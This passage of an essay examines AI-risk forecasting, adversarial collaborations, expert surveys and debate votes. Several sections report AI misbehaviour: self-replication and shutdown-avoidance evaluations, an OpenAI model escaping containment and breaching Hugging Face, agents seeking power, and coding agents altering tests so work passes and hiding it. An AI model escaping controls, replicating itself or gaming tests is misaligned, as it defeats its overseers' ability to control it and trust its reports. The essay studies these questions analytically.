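| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Met |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Unclear |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy its own costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Unclear |
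| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Open until 2030 |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | Not met |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Not met |

The mathematical question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the Millennium Prize problems. For a solution to count, an AI system had to find its key pieces. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, after 88 hours of work by some 10,000 AI agents. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, followed in November. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers is supposed to make the formal ruling, and a ruling of "no" seems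 very unlikely.

The skeptics had considered it twice as likely as the concerned group had that AI would solve one of these problems, so the groups were not divided over whether AI would become very capable. Neither group expected to learn much from the outcome. The question had no value for the median skeptic and only 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. If AI solved one of the problems, the median risk estimates would be 0.12% for skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. If it didn't, they would be 0.10% and about 24%. The concerned group would thus be slightly less worried if AI succeeded, perhaps because AI would have reached such abilities without a disaster.

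People probably cannot predict their reactions this well in ten minutes. A participant who read one line about the Collatz conjecture in 2023 may feel differently after watching thousands of AI agents solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be an easy way to find out.

#### Self-replication and shutdown

The self-replication question is harder to judge. The detailed rules require an evaluation project to show that a model has all three abilities, in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. The project can use its own standard for how effective the model has to be. If several projects disagree, a panel of experts determines the majority view among the projects.

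In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves on computers the models could already access, so the experiment did not show that they could acquire resources. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests covering the whole process of self-replication. The best model could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Neither result meets all three conditions, but both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

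A more recent event bears on the third condition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The escape is evidence that a model can get around controls in the real world, but it isn't the same as self-replication or resisting shutdown.

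The Hugging Face breach is more relevant to the question about developers disabling their own systems. That question lists several kinds of power-seeking, including hacking without being told to and getting around limits set by developers. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 examples of its agents misbehaving, and some of this behavior probably fits the list. But the question also requires that the developer tried to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million to develop, and stopping one agent or tightening its permissions may not count.

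Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw that people would imagine different things when they read the same question. Someone who already fears AI might picture a model fighting off a government trying to turn it off, while a skeptic might picture a result that meets the criteria only on a technicality. If a panel eventually resolves the self-replication question as "yes" because of a laboratory demonstration, skeptics may reasonably say they had a different event in mind when they promised to raise their estimates tenfold.

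#### Forecasting and changes of mind

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still beat the best models by a modest margin. By mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute was saying that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is relevant to the crux. The 2023 question requires an AI system to beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters when both answer the same 100 questions in 2030, so a tie with human forecasts from 2024 doesn't settle it.

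The question is whether at least three of the five alignment researchers will halve their estimates of catastrophic AI risk by 2030. One of them, Nate Soares, was still making the case for alarm at Harvard in March 2026, so the three would probably have to come from the other four.

### A panel that nobody tries to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute also tracks how forecasts change over time without bringing the forecasters together to argue. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who answer a new survey about every month. It includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, but they have no teams, moderators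 or prizes for persuading others.

In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time. Panelists had to say how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, as a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers:

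| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, without an organized debate. Superforecasters changed their estimates more than experts did. That would make sense if they were responding to events, because they had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had in the 2022 tournament. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the institute chose the superforecasters for their forecasting records, not for low expectations of AI. The public's estimates hardly changed, so their distance from the experts' estimates grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

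The averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within one level. This is probably both because people drew opposite lessons from the same nine months and because many of them can't give a stable answer to such a broad question.

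Superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than experts on some measures. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the 2022 tournament they expected slower progress, but the participants and questions were different, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds.

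None of these questions is about danger, and the skeptics in the 2023 project expected powerful AI while putting the risk near zero. The panelists who answered them are fairly optimistic about AI in general. In the eighth survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

#### An error in an earlier question

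Such forecasts are easy to misread. One question in the panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that panelists had instead been asked to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

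A forecast about a vote mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the voters. This would be true even if the question asked for the probability that "rapid" will win. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would recognize it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it didn't. She should then give "rapid" a 36% chance of winning the vote. The actual question was even more confusing because it asked for a share of votes, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it.

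The institute corrected its wording. Ezra Karger and his colleague Connacher Murphy defended the question because a vote gives them something to score in 2030, when people may disagree about how fast progress has been. They also said that the error didn't affect the report's main findings. Those points are fair, but it would take little effort to ask for the plain probability as well, as titotal proposed. The problem hasn't entirely gone away, because the eighth survey still asked experts to forecast a vote. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists.

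Another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, argued in a comment on titotal's post that the slow scenario was so ambitious that it could push everyone's answers upward. In that scenario, AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and household robots load dishwashers. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Later events count against part of that judgment, because the slow scenario also had AI rarely solving difficult research problems. The objection is stronger for robots, and it is a real weakness that panelists could not choose less progress than "slow".

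Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly complains that the institute's short summary of the fifth survey, on when AI would overtake human forecasters, left out important qualifications that were in the full report. Anyone using the panel to track opinion should therefore read the questions as well as the headlines.

### What experts thought of the risk in 2026

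The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophes in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate probabilities for a world where AI progress by 2030 is slow and one where it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
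| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant in the slow-progress scenario, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

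The value of information gives a rough idea of how much the speed of progress matters to these experts. Their median estimate for 2100 was 5% overall, 10% in a rapid world and 2% in a slow one. Someone who held all three estimates could get at most about 8% of the maximum value from learning which world it was. That is more than three times as much as the median concerned participant in 2023 could expect from their group's best question that would be answered by 2030. The comparison is loose because the three medians may come from different people, but it suggests that watching AI progress could change experts' estimates more than most of the 2023 questions would.

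Experts and superforecasters agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. The most common guesses about the type of event were critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks.

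MIT's 2026 study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sounds far more alarming. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Axios reported the estimate for dangerous weapons and mass harm, which was one in five.

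Most of the difference comes from the definition. A summary of the study, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. A tenth of humanity, by comparison, is about 800 million people. The institute's smaller harm event is a better comparison, but the two groups of experts still seem to disagree about it. The panel's answers imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, while the Delphi experts gave at least 10% to each of 18 separate risks. Even if those risks overlap heavily, the chance of at least one of them should be well above 15%. Including intangible harm may explain some of the gap. People also tend to give higher totals when a question divides a danger into many parts.

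### Whether the changes are responses to events

Events are the most natural explanation for the rise in the panel's forecasts about AI progress, because AI improved quickly over the same period. But everyone on the panel lived through the same nine months, so there is no comparison group that missed the news. Panelists had also spent months thinking about AI because the institute kept asking them to, which could itself have changed their forecasts. They could see each other's views in the institute's published results, so a superforecaster who moved toward the experts may have been following them rather than the evidence. The 264 people who answered both times may also follow AI news more closely than those who dropped out.

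Comparing forecasts made before and after an event can sometimes help show whether the event changed them. On May 8, 2026, three days before the eighth survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with an 80% success rate. That task length was twice the figure when the survey opened, and the median expert had expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If people who answered after May 8 gave noticeably higher forecasts than those who answered before, the result would be a plausible reason, although people who answer at the last minute may differ from those who answer early. Assigning response dates at random would address that problem. The institute could also show a report of a new event to a randomly chosen half of the panel, though this would work only if the other half hadn't already heard the news.

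The panel can't yet show how estimates of catastrophe respond to the events on the 2023 list. The ninth survey closed a month before the Hugging Face breach and three months before the Navier–Stokes proof. The tenth, which ended on July 7, was about benefits such as longer lives and faster growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The proof ought to have surprised the panel. In the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave a median 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and it did so about a year later. If the institute repeats its catastrophe questions with the same wording, it can see whether the surprise made experts more worried or barely changed their estimates, as the 2023 participants said it would.

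## Adversarial collaborations in other fields and joint statements on AI

Participants in the 2023 collaboration predicted how future events would change their estimates. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named adversarial collaboration, had little faith in such predictions. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he said that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters". If he was right, the small convergence on AI risk is normal for the method and has little to do with AI.

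### Kahneman's method and his verdict on it

Kahneman first experienced the method in the early 1980s, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he predicted, she would find a way within minutes to reconcile it with her theory. He did the same when she designed a test of his view and the result went against him, and neither of them changed their mind.

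He joked that an unwelcome result gives people 15 extra IQ points. Before an experiment, people reason from their theory to a prediction. They accept the test as fair because it is hard to think of an extra assumption that would let the theory survive the opposite result. Once they know the result, they can work backward to an assumption that reconciles it with their theory, and they sincerely conclude that their only mistake was to think the experiment proved anything.

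The same thing could happen with the crux questions about AI. A skeptic who says that a certain finding would raise her estimate tenfold is predicting her response to something she considers very unlikely. If it happens, she will have much more reason to look for an explanation that leaves her estimate unchanged.

Kahneman worked out formal rules for adversarial collaboration during a dispute with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig. After reading a description of a politically active woman, many people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig claimed that this error, called the conjunction effect, disappears when researchers ask how many out of 100 such women fit each description. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports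 their joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. Asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the effect. But when the researchers also removed the filler items, the effect disappeared with wordings that Hertwig had proposed. Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted these findings differently.

Under the rules they published, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side can then propose another experiment, so it can put its hindsight to legitimate use. The arbiter keeps careful records because people later argue about what they predicted. The method was older than they realized, and an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already run a similar project.

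All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations produced messy results, and in each one both sides had made wrong predictions. He came to see this as a strength of the method. Researchers tend to choose experiments that they expect to support them, while an opponent pushes for the ones most likely to prove them wrong. Kahneman distrusted expert intuition and Gary Klein admired it. After six or seven years of collaboration, they had agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, but neither had changed his general attitude toward it.

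A later project went better. According to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals*, Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth resolved much of their dispute over whether emotional well-being stops improving above a certain income, again with Mellers as referee.

Kahneman also described failing to change his own opinions. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of behavioral priming, including one in which people walked more slowly after thinking about old age. When the evidence for priming collapsed, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not name one important opinion he had changed as a result. Refuting an argument about AI risk may likewise leave a person's estimate of that risk unchanged. The person may honestly give up the argument and keep the estimate, because the argument was never what supported it.

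### What other participants report

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) provide the closest thing to a baseline in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars, including three arbiters, from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit". No one said the results favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough.

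These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had led to a publication or nearly had. They also relied on people's memories instead of measuring beliefs before and after. A scholar who recalls that both sides "moved a little" could be describing a very small change. In the AI project, half of the 22 participants moved at least slightly toward the other camp, so they do not seem unusually stubborn.

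Participants who keep their views may not be stubborn. One arbiter, who had worked on several projects, had never seen anybody change their mind entirely but thought the results had not justified doing so, since both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. The blog post *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), from Replication Index, more harshly criticizes these projects as rare and indecisive, with the two sides often agreeing only that "more research is needed".

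### Two recent cases

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, both sides are equally rigid, or people at the extremes are the most rigid. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of all three views. The group listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and discarded any that even one member considered flawed. This left only one measure, how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

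In two preregistered studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. The researchers balanced the statements politically. For example, some participants read that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others read that state economies do better under Republican governors. A moderator with no first-authored work supporting any of the three views analyzed the data.

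In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, they moved 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates. The whole team agreed on the size and direction of these differences, but had deliberately not set a threshold beforehand for how large a difference would matter. Bowes and colleagues accept that people who think conservatives are more rigid and people who think the two sides are alike can both read the results as support. They say that researchers, themselves included, may need to revise their beliefs, but they don't report measuring whether they did.

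The second case began with a claim that people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to a minority, especially when that group is also a minority in their society. White Americans overestimated the number of Black faces in a mostly white display by more than they overestimated white faces in a mostly Black one. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, suspected that darker faces stood out more against a white background. Using a black background changed the pattern, and dark and light gray circles produced a pattern similar to the original one. The original researchers were not persuaded. In February 2026, Kardosh and Sklar still used the difference between Black and white faces to support their account in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*.

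*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports the two camps' joint work. Language models extracted and organized each side's claims and also suggested experiments, which the researchers refined. Two preregistered experiments varied which group was the minority, both in the display and in the participants' own communities. This design can separate the two explanations. A face contrasts with its background equally for every viewer, so a purely visual effect should not depend on where the viewer lives.

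People overestimated the size of a minority in the display by more when that group was also a minority in their own community. When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. They had both agreed on a test and changed their beliefs, which Bowes and her colleagues cannot show for their own team. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one that lacked the AI, so how much the AI helped is unknown.

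### A joint article by two opposed camps

Opponents in the AI debate have also written together. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, the two sides published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

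At a two-day workshop in July, three participants had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The article lists 11 points of agreement. The first two concern what the group calls strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would be far from normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

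They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that current systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

The article doesn't settle the questions that determine how large the risk is. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, and that automated research could then speed up progress dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to need a long period of learning from the real world, which would limit how fast it develops. They also put more trust in methods for controlling an AI that doesn't share human values, which the *AI 2027* team expects to fail once systems become much more capable than people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal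 Technology*, a separate reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that society can give "speculative" risks a lower priority.

Some estimates did change between April and November, though they were estimates of timing:

| Median date for strong AGI | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
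| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

All three shifted toward expecting slower progress, but they attribute this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, not to their opponents. The article reports no change in Narayanan's or Kapoor's expectations, and it doesn't give anyone's probability of a catastrophe.

Some of the agreement also comes from wording cautious enough for people with very different expectations to accept. All of them think it "possible" that AI will match the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

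The two camps agreed more firmly that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to discover new science independently. Less than a year after this prediction, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether that refutes the prediction depends on whether mathematics counts as science, and on how independent agents are when people choose their problem. The result is at least awkward for both camps, whose agreement did not guarantee that the forecast was right.

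### Which premises people dispute

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used language models to break down statements about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and supporting premises. An earlier version of the paper classified the premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The September 2026 version, which covers episodes up to that March, treats forecasts as a separate type and calls the moral premises "evaluative", meaning claims about what is desirable.

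The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions. They then searched for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
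|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | about 5.5% | about 4% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks a self-modifying system will eventually escape control and that humanity will not get a second chance. Koçak and colleagues summarize the wider debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as something its makers can understand and control, while pessimists see it as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw.

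The small share of evaluative disagreements fits the 2023 collaboration, where the camps mostly disagreed about what would happen. It probably isn't just a failure to detect values, because evaluative premises made up a larger share of the disagreements about AI companions, although that debate had too few arguments for a firm conclusion. A greater concern is that podcast guests choose arguments for an audience, and those may not be the reasons they hold their views. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they were checking how well the models had extracted each argument, not how well they had classified the disagreements.

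### Why no experiment can settle a forecast for 2100

Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* warns that the method works less well when people disagree about values or about what counts as valid evidence. Values seem to be a minor problem in the debate over existential risk, which is about causes and forecasts, but the disagreement over evidence is serious because concerned participants give weight to long theoretical arguments that skeptics distrust. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, anticipated this difficulty, noting that the two sides may have little to test if both rely on thought experiments.

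The researchers studying minority faces could change one thing at a time, recruit as many people as they needed and get an answer quickly. Their theories also predicted different results for the same experiment. A forecast for 2100 concerns a single future that nobody can rerun with safer AI or stricter laws, and its outcome will be known too late to be useful. People can only look for earlier signs, and the July workshop suggests the two camps expect many of the same ones.

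Suppose an event before 2029 has a 50% chance of happening if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and a 45% chance if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, seeing the event should move someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% to only 27%, and someone who puts it at 0.1% to 0.11%. It would take about 22 independent events of this kind to match one piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Laboratory researchers can build up weak evidence by recruiting more people, but AI events are seldom independent, because one advance in the technology can cause many of them.

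Experiments can still test some of the causal premises. Researchers could measure how often monitors catch a model that hides what it is doing, or whether a particular kind of training makes models resist shutdown. Opponents could agree on such a test and change their minds based on the result. But they would also have to agree on how far a result from today's systems applies to much more capable ones, and the losing side could most easily use that question to explain away the result, as Kahneman described.

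### What a joint statement is worth if nobody changes sides

Kahneman thought that adversarial collaboration could advance a field even when the adversaries didn't change their minds, because bystanders can see whether a theory is improving or just being defended with excuses, even if the person who proposed it can't. Priming researchers never conceded, he said, but everyone now knows that a graduate student shouldn't stake a career on a priming study. In the AI debate, the bystanders include legislators, who have to act before the debate ends. They can learn from the joint article that disagreement about when strong AGI will arrive is no reason to delay audits or whistleblower protections, since people on both sides want these measures.

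The article is weaker evidence about more costly policies, such as a pause in development or a licensing system, because none of its 11 points concerns them and the size of the risk would matter more there. It also represents a handful of people who were willing to write together and may have agreed on most of these points before they met.

Kahneman recommended this kind of writing as a replacement for hostile exchanges. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio*, he advised opponents to write a joint section on what they agree about and separate sections on where they differ. The AI article covers the agreements thoroughly but the differences more briefly, and mostly without numbers. The group says it is developing measurements to show which of the two futures is approaching. To make them useful, each camp should write down beforehand how far a given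 result would move its estimates and how large a result would have to be to count.

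## Debates and talks with votes before and after

Kahneman thought bystanders could learn from a dispute even when the people in it don't. Audience votes before and after public talks and debates are a rough test of this. After a talk at Harvard in March 2026, the audience was more worried about AI on average. After a debate in Toronto in June 2023, the audience seemed slightly less worried, although the organizers had trouble counting the votes.

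### The Harvard event

Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised an evening with Nate Soares "in conversation with" Greg Kestin. According to the notice, the scramble to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction." There was no opposing speaker.

*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that Soares began with a story about mad scientists who breed highly intelligent razor crabs and plan to let them run factories and weapons. He said people should worry before the crabs start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, then showed headlines about AI models that had already done so. His main argument was that developers train AI systems instead of designing their inner workings, so a system learns to pursue a stand-in for what its makers wanted. For example,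 a coding agent asked to fix a failing program sometimes changes the tests instead. If the user objects, it apologizes, but sometimes does it again and hides it better. Soares wanted to halt the development of superintelligence but keep self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots.

Kestin then raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, which may help them understand human goals better than earlier AI could. The objections were serious, but Soares was the only guest answering them, and a moderator who raises an objection may not press it as hard as a skeptic who believes it.

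Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved up one band, but 54 people (61%) chose the same band both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. In log odds, the average rose about as much as the concerned participants' average fell over eight weeks in 2023.

The people who moved were mostly those who had known least about the subject:

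| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining listener had heard nothing about the subject before and also moved up.

This pattern depends more on how many people changed their estimates than on how much they changed them. The nine people with a little familiarity who raised their estimates did so by about 20 points on average, which is one band in the middle of the scale. The 12 with moderate familiarity who raised theirs must have done so by about 25 points or more to produce their group's average.

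### What explains the gradient

The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to some listeners and familiar to others. This may also be why experts changed their views so little in the 2023 collaboration. The Harvard figures fit this explanation well. Of the 42 people who called themselves experts or said they had heard a great deal, 32 gave the same answer before and after.

Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that the experts became less worried because they could better appreciate the questions Kestin raised, such as the one about language models. But only two experts changed their votes. If each had been equally likely to become more or less worried, there would have been a one in four chance of both becoming less worried. The result for experts is therefore better read as no change than as a reversal.

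The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the gradient. People reported how familiar they had been with the arguments only after the event. Listeners who found the talk surprising might have realized how little they had known, while those who found it unconvincing might have felt more like experts. Asking about familiarity before the talk would have avoided this problem.

The 40–60% band was labelled "roughly a coin flip", so a newcomer with no idea of the answer could easily have picked it to mean "I don't know". If she then moved up to the next band, "more likely than not", that might have meant only that she found Soares convincing. Newcomers using the middle band this way would help explain why people who knew little about the subject started at about the same level as those who knew a lot.

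Kestin and Soares observed more upward moves than downward ones. They report that the data are 3,734 times as likely under the proportion they observed as they would be if the two were equally common. That makes it very unlikely that people were answering at random the second time, but it doesn't show why the answers rose. The cause could be good arguments, politeness toward the speaker, or the lack of a strong opponent.

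#### Confidence

Listeners' average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on the five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Those with a little prior familiarity gained the most, 0.8 points. People whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that these people had really updated their beliefs.

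People who hear a persuasive one-sided talk would probably find its account of the future more likely and feel surer about it, whether or not it was true, because they hear no detailed rival account. A newcomer who instead heard two capable opponents debate for an hour might end up less confident, because she would learn how much the experts dispute.

Before the talk, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with their estimates. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates. If the more knowledgeable listeners were better judges, the talk led newcomers away from the better answer. But the newcomers may have been the ones responding properly, if the more knowledgeable listeners had stopped considering arguments years ago.

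#### Who came and what they answered

The talk was held at Harvard, but only 25 of the 89 were students, faculty or university staff, and just four were undergraduates. The audience was also unusually worried about AI. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

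Survey respondents were told to assume largely unimpeded development. But Soares also argued that humanity could still stop it, and The Tech reports that he stressed the "If" at the start of his book's title. If he convinced a listener both that unrestrained development would be disastrous and that governments could prevent it, her answer to the survey should rise, while her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe might fall. The Harvard figures are therefore not comparable with the expert panel's 5%, which was not based on that assumption.

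Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this can meaningfully shift how people see the risk, especially newcomers. That fairly summarizes what people said at the end of the evening. But Soares was both a co-author and the speaker whose persuasiveness the study measured, and the study had no control group or follow-up survey.

### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates, a series held in Toronto, ask ticket-holders to vote on a motion before and after hearing both sides. On June 22, 2023, the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Unlike at Harvard, the speakers who defended the skeptical case believed it. All four speakers made a six-minute opening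 statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, gives the most detailed account of the vote. He openly and firmly sided with Bengio and Tegmark. At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. They first reported 61% for and 39% against. They later posted 64% to 36%, according to a comment under von Wendt's post.

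Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that LeCun and Mitchell won by a swing of three points. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a gain of four. Rounding could explain the difference, but the missing voters are a more serious problem.

Nobody outside the organization seems to know how many people replied to the email. If half of those who had voted for the motion replied, and 57% of those who had voted against it, the second count would be 64% to 36% even if no one had changed their mind. People who had enjoyed seeing a popular view challenged might well have been more eager to reply.

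Random switching could also have produced the result. Econlib cites the economist Robin Hanson's point that defending an unpopular position is one of the best predictors of winning such a vote, because the popular side has more supporters to lose. If each member of the Toronto audience had a 10% chance of switching sides for no good reason, the motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, falling from 67% to 63.6%, which rounds to the official 64%.

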